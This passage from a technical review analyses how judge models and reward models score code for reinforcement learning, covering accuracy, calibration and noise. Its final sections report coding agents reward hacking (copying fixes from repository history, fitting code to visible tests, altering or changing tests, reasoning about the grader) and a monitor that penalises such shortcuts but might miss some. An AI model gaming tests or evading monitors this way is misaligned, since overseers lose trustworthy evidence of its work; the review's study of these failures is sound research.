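| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 0.714 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 0.714 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 0.786 | 36.1% |

The two rank correlations here are for models, not programs. Eight models make 28 pairs. The tau values correspond to 24 and 25 pairs in the same order as the human ranking, so the judge model that looks better on these measures is ahead by one pair.

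*The Verification Horizon* does not define the last column, which covers 15,698 comparisons, but it presumably shows how often the judge and the human annotators preferred the same page. Ties probably count as a third outcome, in which case random guessing would agree about a third of the time. If there were only two possible outcomes, agreement of 34% to 41% would be worse than chance, and the judge would be unlikely to have ranked the models so well. The strict instructions spread the scores out more and raised agreement slightly, which is consistent with ties being a separate outcome. Either way, the judge often disagreed with people about which of two pages was better.

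Qwen3.6-Max ranked the models better than Qwen3.7-Plus did but agreed with people less often on single comparisons. A developer who chooses an evaluator by how well it ranks models could therefore pick the one that is worse at comparing individual programs.

The team also cites this table as evidence that rubrics bring the judge closer to human opinion. Every row used a rubric, so the table can't show what the rubric contributed.

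#### Votes on pairs of programs

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, tested judges directly on single comparisons. They ran a public website where users saw two programs written by anonymous models for the same request, could run and edit both, and voted on which was better. After removing conversations with fewer than two turns or no executed code, they had 4,731 votes. In their BigCodeReward benchmark, a judge model predicts each vote as a win for one program, a win for the other, or a tie. A vote that both programs were bad counts as a tie.

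The judges made each prediction twice, once from the code alone and once with the execution results, such as logs and screenshots.

| Judge model | Code alone | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 44.2% | 46.2% |

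The best of the 15 judges was correct about two-thirds of the time. Execution results helped 13 of them, which supports the Qwen Team's decision to make its evaluator run programs. The same results made the two InternVL3 models less accurate, so more evidence does not always improve a judge. The top judge improved most on requests for diagrams, which are easier to judge by looking at them than by imagining them from the code. Its accuracy on those requests rose from 56.4% to 76.5%.

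These judges are from 2025 or earlier, and current models probably do better. The judges also received only the initial screenshot of an interactive program, while the voters could click through it. Perfect accuracy isn't a realistic target either, since two users could reasonably prefer different programs. Still, a training reward has to get this kind of comparison right, and the judges' accuracy is far lower than the correlations usually reported for model rankings.

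### Why ranking models well is not enough

A judge can rank models well and still be poor at comparing individual programs, because random errors average out over many tasks. Suppose model A's page is really better than model B's on 70% of 671 tasks, and a judge identifies the better page only 60% of the time. The judge will prefer A on about 54% of the tasks (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Over 671 tasks, this gives A roughly a 98% chance of coming out ahead overall, even though the judge is wrong about 40% of the individual pairs. Reinforcement learning computes advantages directly from the individual scores, so errors in those scores affect the training signal.

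*Vision2Code* (Periasami, Wang and Dhingra, 2026) measured how closely two judge models agree. Its benchmark asks models to write code that redraws an image, such as a chart or a circuit diagram, and both judges score each result from 0 to 5. The judges ranked all nine tested models in the same order, and their average scores for the models had a correlation of 0.999. On 4,845 individual outputs, the correlation was 0.936.

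In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team draws too strong a conclusion from stable rankings. The team had another web page judge, which operates each page in a real browser, score the same pages from 300 tasks five times. It then converted the scores into Elo ratings, which summarize how often a model's pages win. Across runs, the ratings had a standard deviation of 8.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4 for a version of Qwen3.7-Max, and the two models were about 40 points apart. The paper infers that the judge is stable enough to tell models apart and to serve as a training reward. The first conclusion follows from the data, but the second would require evidence that individual scores are repeatable.

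Some systematic errors in a judge's scores still leave the ranking of models intact. If stronger models also write tidier code, a judge that rewards tidiness would rank the models correctly without checking whether any program works. During training, all the programs in a group come from the same generator, so tidiness no longer indicates a stronger model, and the judge would reward the tidiest program whether or not it was correct.

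#### Correlations over mixed samples

If the programs come from different tasks and models, a high correlation on individual programs can mislead for the same reason as the pooled AUC of the agentic rubrics. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of three Claude models with those of humans on 200 samples of web programming. Some samples were new websites, which an agent opened in a browser and tested against a fixed checklist, discarding any score without evidence such as a screenshot or a log. The others were edits and repairs to existing sites.

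| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New websites | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Edits | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Repairs | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Cost per sample | $4.66 | $2.34 | $1.02 |

These Pearson correlations are not comparable to the best evaluator's 0.708 on NL2Repo, although they are much higher. The NL2Repo figure is an average of correlations computed within each task. The WebCompass figures appear to combine samples from different tasks and from models whose overall scores range from 28 to 67 out of 100, so the judge's ability to tell a weak model from a strong one raises the correlation.

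That credit can be large. Suppose human scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points between groups of programs and only 5 points within a group. A judge gets the average of every group exactly right but scores the programs inside each group at random, with the same spread as the human scores. Its overall correlation with the human scores would be

$$r = \frac{20^2}{20^2 + 5^2} = 0.94$$

This judge would work very well for a benchmark but would be useless as a reward. Nothing suggests that Claude Opus 4.5 is such a judge, but a correlation of 0.94 over a mixed sample doesn't rule it out.

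This hardly matters for Lei and colleagues, who wanted to rank models. Their automatic and human rankings mostly differed by at most one place. But the price would matter for training. At $4.66 per program, a single step with the 1,024 rollouts Li and colleagues used would cost about $4,800.

#### Inserting known errors

Periasami and colleagues also collected four human ratings for each of 180 outputs. Their two judges' scores had Pearson correlations of 0.836 and 0.849 with the average human rating. Under a standard reliability formula, the reported agreement among the four raters implies that a fifth person's ratings would correlate with that average at roughly 0.83. The judges therefore tracked the average rating about as closely as another person would, but this sample also mixes tasks and models.

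Another of their experiments avoids the mixing. They took 71 programs that both judges had scored at 4.5 or higher and inserted one error into each, such as a missing chart bar or a gap in a circuit. The correct order of each original and its damaged version was therefore known without tests or human votes. One judge gave the damaged version a lower total score in 66 of the 71 cases, and the other did so in all 71. Neither ever scored the damaged version higher. Most of the errors that the judges failed to penalize in the right category were in geometry, such as a trapezoid with one shortened side.

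The experiment is probably easier than real training, since a single fault stands out in the nearly perfect original images. A similar test would still be a good check for a repository evaluator. A developer could break one requirement in a working program, such as the import of the main package, and see whether the score drops more than it does for a misspelled message.

Periasami and colleagues also found some support for letting a serious fault limit the whole score. Their formula takes a weighted average of four category scores and caps the total when an essential category scores too low. Replacing the chosen weights with equal ones lowered the correlation with human ratings by 0.001 for one judge and 0.005 for the other. Removing the caps lowered it by 0.019 and 0.017, respectively. These differences are small and come from 180 outputs, but they are consistent with the argument that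 no set of weights can replace a requirement on which the others depend.

#### The spread of quality within a group

NL2Repo avoids the problem of mixed tasks, but its programs still differ more than those in a training group. They come from several models, and the team selected the programs with the most varied test scores. Rollouts from a single generator are often closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

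Suppose an evaluator's score equals the test score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. If two programs' test scores differ by 0.4, the evaluator orders them correctly 92% of the time, so a set of such pairs would give a tau of 0.84. If the scores differ by 0.05, it orders them correctly 57% of the time and tau falls to 0.14, even though the evaluator is just as accurate. The tau of 0.579 for Claude Opus 4.7 therefore likely overstates how well it would order 16 attempts by the same generator.

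A more relevant validation set would use groups of rollouts from the generator in training. It would need to be replaced regularly, because *The Verification Horizon* warns that an evaluator calibrated on weak generators may fail to distinguish among the better programs that a stronger one writes.

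## What evaluator errors do to reinforcement learning

An evaluator can damage training in four ways. It can misrank programs, give them scores that are too close together, add random noise, or be miscalibrated, meaning that its scores do not match the success rates they seem to represent. Each fault affects the generator through the advantages, and some do much less harm than others.

Suppose a faultless evaluator would score four programs for the same task 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10. A score of 8 means that 80% of programs with that score do what the user wants. The table shows how several faults change the advantages. It omits noise, which changes the scores differently each time.

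| Evaluator | Scores | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 8, 6, 4, 2 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +4.00, +1.33, −1.33, −4.00 |
| Reverses the middle pair | 8, 4, 6, 2 | +1.34, −0.45, +0.45, −1.34 | +4.00, −1.33, +1.33, −4.00 |
| Squeezes the scores together | 5.3, 5.1, 4.9, 4.7 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +0.40, +0.13, −0.13, −0.40 |
| Adds 2 to every score | 10, 8, 6, 4 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +4.00, +1.33, −1.33, −4.00 |
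| Inflates the middling scores | 9, 8.5, 8, 2 | +0.75, +0.57, +0.40, −1.72 | +2.83, +2.17, +1.50, −6.50 |

The reversed pair gives the second program a negative advantage and the third a positive one. Adding 2 to every score is a calibration error that has no effect, because both algorithms subtract the group's average. Inflating the middling scores is also a calibration error. It preserves the order but gives the third program a positive advantage when it should have a negative one.

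### Misordered pairs

Measures such as Kendall's tau count every reversed pair equally, but the effect on training depends on which pair is reversed. If the evaluator in the example reversed the two worst programs, both would still get negative advantages, and the generator would move away from them. If it reversed the best and the worst, the update would push hardest towards the worst program.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts reward errors by their effect on training. An error usually does no harm if the wrongly scored program still scores below the generator's average, unless that program is the best one. An error on a program the generator almost never writes hardly matters either. Scoring a mediocre program lower than it deserves even helps training.

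The grid task shows how such an error could help. In the paper's simplest model, each possible output has its own adjustable logit (the number that sets its probability), and training changes it at the rate

$$\text{rate for program } y = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the program's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar{r}$ the average reward. Suppose the generator writes the brute-force program 20% of the time, a correct program 1% of the time, and worthless programs otherwise. If the brute-force program earns 0.84, its rate is 0.132 and the correct program's is 0.008, so the dead end gains about 16 times as fast. If the evaluator gives the brute-force program 0 instead, its rate is slightly negative and the correct program gains the most. The paper proves that the delay caused by a mediocre output can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough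 at the start.

The result depends on how similar the mediocre program is to the best one. When they share features, moving towards the mediocre program does not necessarily hinder learning the best one. A low score for brute force would therefore help, but giving a low score to the program that needs one repair could remove a useful step towards a correct solution. The proofs assume a single task, exact gradients, and a model much simpler than a neural network.

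The researchers tested whether the theory helps in choosing an evaluator. They changed the usual accuracy measure to ignore a misranking when the worse outputs still score below the generator's average, then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The experiments covered chat tasks and used another reward model in place of human judgement. The results suggest that a developer who knows only how often an evaluator ranks pairs correctly can't predict much about the training run.

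Faulty tests also rank programs incorrectly. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used its task-quality judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, then trained a model on pass/fail rewards. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but barely changed them on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gain may have come from clearer instructions rather than fewer reward errors.

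### Scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a generator can learn very slowly even from an evaluator that orders every pair of outputs correctly. The speed also depends on the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the outputs the generator currently produces. If the evaluator gives nearly the same score to everything the generator is likely to write, no small change to the generator raises the average score by much, so the gradient is close to zero.

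Razin and colleagues showed that the gradient also stays small for a while, because its own rate of change is small when the variance is low. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

If all score differences shrink by a factor of 10, the variance shrinks by a factor of 100 and this minimum training time grows by a factor of 4.6, though the actual slowdown can be greater. Training can be fast even with an evaluator that misorders nearly every pair of outputs, if it scores one good output far above all the others.

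They tested this on chat prompts with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. One reward model served as the true reward. The researchers trained five others to imitate it, each on a different mixture of the generator's own outputs and outputs from an existing dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that kept all outputs in the same order but moved their scores closer together. The table leaves out two of the five mixtures.

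| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

With RLOO, the squeezed reward improved the generator much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imitations raised the true reward even faster than training on the true reward itself. Over longer training, the gains from imitations leveled off sooner and could reverse, because the generator learned to exploit their errors.

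After one pass, the rise in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own outputs. The negative correlation comes from at most seven rewards, one of which the researchers had built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so it does not show that accuracy is harmful. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

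The variance of the reward depends on the generator as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can work well for training one generator and poorly for another. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset but low accuracy on the generator's own outputs worked poorly for training.

These theorems describe the gradient of the average reward, which RLOO estimates. GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes a uniform squeeze, as the third row of the first table shows, but only if some scores still differ. If the evaluator rounded to whole numbers, all four squeezed scores would become 5, leaving GRPO no differences to rescale.

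### Random noise

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which helps when scores are squeezed together but amplifies noise when the small differences are only noise. Suppose the generator writes four equally good programs, and the evaluator scores them 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1. The standard deviation is 0.071, so the GRPO advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The push towards the last program is stronger than the push towards the best program in the faultless example (+1.34), even though the last program is no better than the others. RLOO gives advantages of −0.13, 0, 0 and +0.13. If all four programs pass the tests, or all four fail, a binary reward gives each an advantage of 0.

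With two rollouts, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Scores of 7.9 and 8.0 then have the same effect as scores of 2 and 9. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies division by the standard deviation, rather than the choice of baseline, as the step that changes what GRPO optimizes.

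*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the sum of a true value and a random error. The share of the score variance that comes from noise is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \tau^2}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the error and $\sigma_f$ that of the true quality within the group. For an evaluator whose error has a standard deviation of half a point out of 10, a large group of rollouts would give these values:

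| Spread of true quality | Share of variance from noise | Typical GRPO advantage | Typical RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A generator whose attempts grow more alike during training moves down this table, even if the evaluator stays the same. Its updates shrink under RLOO, but under GRPO they keep their full size and increasingly consist of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of a task's gradient under GRPO. For a fixed amount of noise, the bound is inversely proportional to both the variance of the rewards and the number of rollouts. If the variance fell to a tenth, the developer would need ten times as many rollouts to keep the same bound.

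Purely random errors waste updates and make training less stable, but they favor no particular kind of program, so their effects partly cancel over many groups and do not steer the generator in any particular direction. Errors that depend on something the generator controls, such as the number of comments, do not cancel.

Binary rewards largely avoid the amplification. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it scales the advantages in one group by at most 1.51 times as much as in another. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with rewards that average many people's votes. In its recommendation task, up to 40 people each named items they would like, and an item's reward was the share of people who named it. When only one list in a group contained a named item, GRPO gave that item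 the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named it. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. The same reward trained another model without trouble after the researchers added a control on length, so they describe the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

One remedy is to drop the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* dropped it for a reward model's dense scores, and the trained model's answers improved in both quality and variety. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. None of these tasks involved code, but the arithmetic applies to any graded score. Without the division, however, scores squeezed into a narrow range slow training down again, so the better choice depends on whether small differences in an evaluator's scores reflect real differences in quality.

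Developers can also reduce the noise itself. Grading every program four times and averaging the scores halves the standard deviation of the error, but requires four times as much grading. In the middle row of the table, this would reduce the noise share from 50% to 20%. Sharing one rubric among all the rollouts for a task reduces noise more and takes less computation. If true quality varies by 0.05 within the group, the noise levels that Gerek and colleagues measured for rubrics give a noise share of 14% with a shared rubric and 72% with a new one for each rollout.

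### Measuring discrimination and calibration

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, a joint project of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Qwen Team, studied which properties of an evaluator matter for training agents that repair repositories. They used two measures besides the gain from picking the top-scored attempt. One is the AUC, which Raghavendra and colleagues also used for their rubrics. With ties counting as half, its formula is

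$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-)$$

where $s_+$ is the score of a random successful attempt and $s_-$ that of a random failed one. A value of 0.5 is chance.

The other measure, expected calibration error (ECE), checks whether a score can serve as a probability of success. The researchers sort the attempts into ten bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of attempts that succeeded:

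$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{success rate}_m - \text{average score}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of attempts. Suppose half the attempts score 0.9 and 60% of those succeed, while the other half score 0.3 and 30% of those succeed. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

#### Two evaluators with the same selection gain

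Shum and colleagues trained two evaluators, A and B, that were about equally good at selection but led to very different reinforcement learning runs. The AUC and ECE values come from the conference version of *SWE-RM* (2026).

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from picking the top-scored attempt | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Result of reinforcement learning | Steady improvement | Unstable, then collapse |
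| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successful to failed examples | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Models that wrote the examples | Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Sources of tasks | Several | SWE-rebench only |

Evaluator B's top picks were about as good as A's, but B gave low scores to some successful attempts and high scores to some failed ones. The experiment shows that a developer can't choose a training reward by its selection gain alone. It doesn't show whether poor calibration caused B's failure, since B also had a lower AUC and differed from A in three aspects of its training data.

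Where B's examples came from may matter. B had seen only attempts by Claude, but the generator in these experiments was a Qwen model. Razin and colleagues' results suggest that such an evaluator could be less accurate on the generator's attempts, however well it did on other models' attempts.

The final evaluator, also called SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters. Like the reward model that Raghavendra and colleagues built, it turns the probabilities of YES and NO into a score, but it reads the whole trajectory as well as the patch. Shum and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 trajectories labeled by running tests. Calibration generally improved with more data, though not at every step. ECE fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to 0.067 with 100,000. The model also needed an unusually long context. It could score only 12.5% of trajectories with a 32,000-token context, but all of them with 256,000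 tokens. Qwen3-Coder-Max's result on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.0% to 74.6% when SWE-RM chose among 32 attempts.

### Adding the score to the test result

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score $s$, a number between 0 and 1, to the test result:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the attempt is unfinished} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

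A passing attempt gets at least 1 and a failing one at most 1, so the evaluator can't rank a failing attempt above a passing one. But it can rank an unfinished attempt above a finished one that fails. For example, an unfinished attempt with $s = 0.9$ gets 0.4, while a finished failure with $s = 0.2$ gets 0.2.

The training algorithm was GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), which clips updates differently from GRPO but calculates advantages in the same way. The effect of the added score depends on whether the tests already separate the group:

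| Test results and evaluator scores | Advantages from tests alone | Advantages from the sum |
|---|---|---|
| One pass (0.6), three failures (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.72, −0.41, −0.57, −0.74 |
| Four failures (0.12, 0.10, 0.10, 0.08) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

In the mixed group, the score makes only small adjustments. In the group where everything fails, the score alone determines the update, and the division turns a difference of 0.04 into a full-sized update. The same happens when every attempt passes, so the hybrid reward protects against a misleading evaluator only when test results differ within a group. SWE-RM learned to predict test results, so perfect predictions would give all the passing attempts the same score. Any differences between their scores come either from prediction errors or from faults that the evaluator detected and the tests missed.

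Shum and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with four rewards, using 16 rollouts per task for about 100 steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt. For two of the rewards, the paper reports the SWE-bench Verified results only as curves.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
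| Tests plus SWE-RM score | 54.8 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM score only | Curve only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 51.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated evaluator only | Curve only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid reward beat tests alone on all five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 3.0 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a 3.0-point gain is 15 of the 500 tasks, which is less than the standard error of about 3.2 points for the difference between two independent results on that many tasks. The agreement across benchmarks adds some support, but each row of results comes from one trained model, and a lucky training run would raise that model's scores on every benchmark. The hybrid reward also adds both an evaluator score and a 0.5 penalty for unfinished attempts, while the tests-only reward is just 0 or 1. Shum and colleagues did not report a run with the tests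 and the penalty but no evaluator score, so some of the 3 points could come from teaching the agent to finish.

Training on SWE-RM's score alone worked about as well as training on tests, with results between 0.3 points lower and 1.3 points higher on the four benchmarks with printed values. On SWE-bench Verified, the score-only run improved faster at first and then fell behind the hybrid. An evaluator trained on test results from other tasks could supply the reward for tasks without usable tests. The experiment didn't cover this case directly, since all the training tasks came from collections with tests.

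On Terminal Bench, which sets tasks in a command-line environment, the generator trained with the evaluator in the last row scored half as much as the one trained with tests alone. Shum and colleagues call this evaluator poorly calibrated, but they also describe its AUC as lower, and they had trained it on only 5,000 examples, all by Claude and all from SWE-rebench. A bad evaluator can therefore do serious harm, but this result doesn't show which of its faults was responsible.

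### Does calibration make the gradient correct?

Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for calibration. Let $c$ be 1 if an attempt is correct and 0 if not, let $s$ be its score, and let $g$ be the direction of weight change that makes the attempt more probable. The ideal update is the average of $c\,g$, and the evaluator's is the average of $s\,g$. They argue that if the score is calibrated, meaning that a fraction $s$ of the attempts with score $s$ are correct, the two averages are equal and the evaluator introduces no bias.

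This conclusion does not follow. Consider an evaluator that ignores the code and gives every attempt the same score $p$, the generator's average success rate. It is perfectly calibrated, because a share $p$ of the attempts with that score succeed. But its average update is

$$E[p\,g] = p\,E[g] = 0$$

since the probabilities of all possible attempts must sum to 1, and the generator can't make all of them more likely at once. The ideal update is generally not 0. GRPO and RLOO would also give every attempt an advantage of 0, so this evaluator teaches nothing.

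The argument leaves out differences among attempts with the same score. For a calibrated evaluator, the gap between the two updates is

$$E[c\,g] - E[s\,g] = E\big[\text{Cov}(c, g \mid s)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average covariance between correctness and direction among attempts that share a score. If correct programs that use one method and incorrect programs that use another both score 0.5, the ideal update favors the correct method, while the evaluator's update treats the two alike. The difference between the updates disappears only if the evaluator scores the two methods differently.

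Poor calibration can likewise be harmless. Suppose an evaluator gives every correct program 0.7 and every incorrect one 0.2, and half the programs are correct. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25, worse than evaluator B's 0.210. But it produces the same GRPO advantages as a perfect test, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the shift and the change of scale. Shum and colleagues say their analysis extends easily to GRPO and GSPO, but it leaves out these steps.

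Miscalibration does not always add variance to the gradient, although they argue that it does. An evaluator that gives correct programs 0.5 and incorrect ones 0 is miscalibrated, but it halves every term in the update and so reduces the variance to a quarter of what rewards of 1 and 0 would produce.

#### AUC across tasks

Shum and colleagues' argument about AUC has a similar gap. They reason that a fraction 1 − AUC of the pairs of successful and failed attempts push the generator in the wrong direction. But their AUC pools 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks, so it has the same weakness as the pooled AUC of the agentic rubrics.

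Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. An evaluator gives every attempt at an easy task 0.9 and every attempt at a hard one 0.1. A random successful attempt comes from an easy task with probability 0.9, and a random failed one comes from a hard task with probability 0.9. The evaluator therefore orders 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the success-failure pairs correctly and ties on another 0.18. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The ECE is 0 because each score equals the task's success rate. Both figures are better than SWE-RM's results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max (0.768 and 0.047), but the generator learns nothing because all attempts within a group get the same score.

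Unlike this evaluator, A and B must have at least some ability to tell attempts at the same task apart, because picking the top-scored attempt improved results with both. But the AUC gap of 0.095 between them could partly reflect a difference in how well they recognize hard tasks. The average AUC within a task, which Gerek and colleagues reported for rubrics, would show how much of the gap affected training.

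#### Separating calibration from ranking

Calibration does matter for some uses of a score. In rejection sampling, a cutoff of 0.8 sets a different standard for different tasks if the scores are inflated on only some of them. In the hybrid reward, the scale of the score determines its weight relative to the 1 point for passing the tests. Distorting the spacing between scores can also change the sign of an advantage, as the inflated middling scores did in the first table.

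*SWE-RM* reports that varying the ratio of successful to failed training examples changed an evaluator's calibration far more than its ranking. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the evaluator trained with a ratio of 2 to 1 had an AUC of 0.755 and an ECE of 0.121, while the one trained with a ratio of 1 to 8 had an AUC of 0.738 and an ECE of 0.541. The attempts they selected succeeded almost equally often, at 71.0% and 70.6%. Training a generator with each of these evaluators would have come closer to isolating the effect of calibration than comparing A with B, but the paper reports no such experiment.

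To isolate the effect of score spacing, a developer could train two generators with the same evaluator, one on its scores $s$ and the other on $s^3$. Cubing turns 0.9 into 0.73 and 0.5 into 0.125, which spoils the calibration of a well-calibrated evaluator but keeps all programs in the same order, so the AUC and the selection gain do not change. Any difference between the two generators beyond the usual variation between runs would come from the spacing of the scores.

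## Reward hacking of tests and of evaluators

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the gap between the reward and the intended task. A generator trained on test results can learn to pass the tests without solving the task, and one trained on an evaluator's scores can learn to write programs that look better than they are. When the generator can reliably trigger an error that raises its reward, each update makes the behavior behind that error more likely.

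### Shortcuts to a passing test

The tests for a repository task check an agent's final code, not how the agent produced it, so a patch copied from the original project passes just as an independent fix does. *The Verification Horizon* treats such a pass as a special kind of false positive. The agent exploits a weakness in the environment, whereas wrong programs pass the faulty test suites described earlier by accident.

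The Qwen Team ran an automated review of its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at training tasks. It had already removed later commits from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
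| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Altering the test set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these behaviors were associated with a lower pass rate, which the team takes as a sign that its precautions had removed much of their benefit. Retrieving the fix was associated with a pass rate 12 points above average. Neither comparison shows cause and effect. If agents turn to shortcuts mainly when they are stuck on harder tasks, retrieval could raise the pass rate by more than 12 points. Some of the behavior may also be harmless. In one of the paper's examples of changed tests, an agent added its own test file to reproduce a bug.

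In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, after blocking the network and removing every trace of the later fix. Nearly every model still tried to recover the fix, and some went on to search the rest of the file system. More models tried on harder problems. These figures count attempts, since none could succeed. Gui also defines cheating more narrowly than the Qwen Team does, treating routine browsing of a project's history as honest work.

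Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. The study examined only finished models, so it can't confirm this, but the arithmetic of a binary reward makes it plausible. If 15 honest attempts at a hard task fail and a sixteenth passes by a shortcut, the shortcut gets a GRPO advantage of 3.87, the largest possible in a group of 16. On an easy task where the 15 honest attempts pass, the shortcut's advantage is 0. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that hacking became less common when the training set contained easier problems, which fits this account.

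### Monitoring the whole attempt

To discourage shortcuts, the Qwen Team added a monitor to reinforcement learning. It logs an agent's commands, network access, file reads and edits, and final patch, and compares them with a list of high-risk patterns. A match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects new attempts, particularly those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team then adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

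The table compares Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. A clean pass is one that did not trigger the monitor. The last column is the sum of the previous two.

| Benchmark | Monitor in training | Clean passes | Passes by monitored shortcuts | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.73% | 23.76% | 74.49% |
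| SWE-bench Multilingual | Yes | 66.33% | 0.84% | 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 33.43% | 20.61% | 54.04% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Yes | 50.27% | 0.13% | 50.40% |
| Average | No | 40.22% | 28.57% | 68.79% |
| Average | Yes | 60.53% | 0.56% | 61.09% |

On average, the share of attempts that passed through a shortcut the monitor detected fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. But the same monitor was used to penalize shortcuts in training and to identify clean passes in the results. If the generator learned a shortcut that the monitor misses, those passes would be counted as clean, so the true rate of hacking could be higher than 0.56%. The team doesn't report a review by people or by a second monitor kept out of training, either of which could measure the difference.

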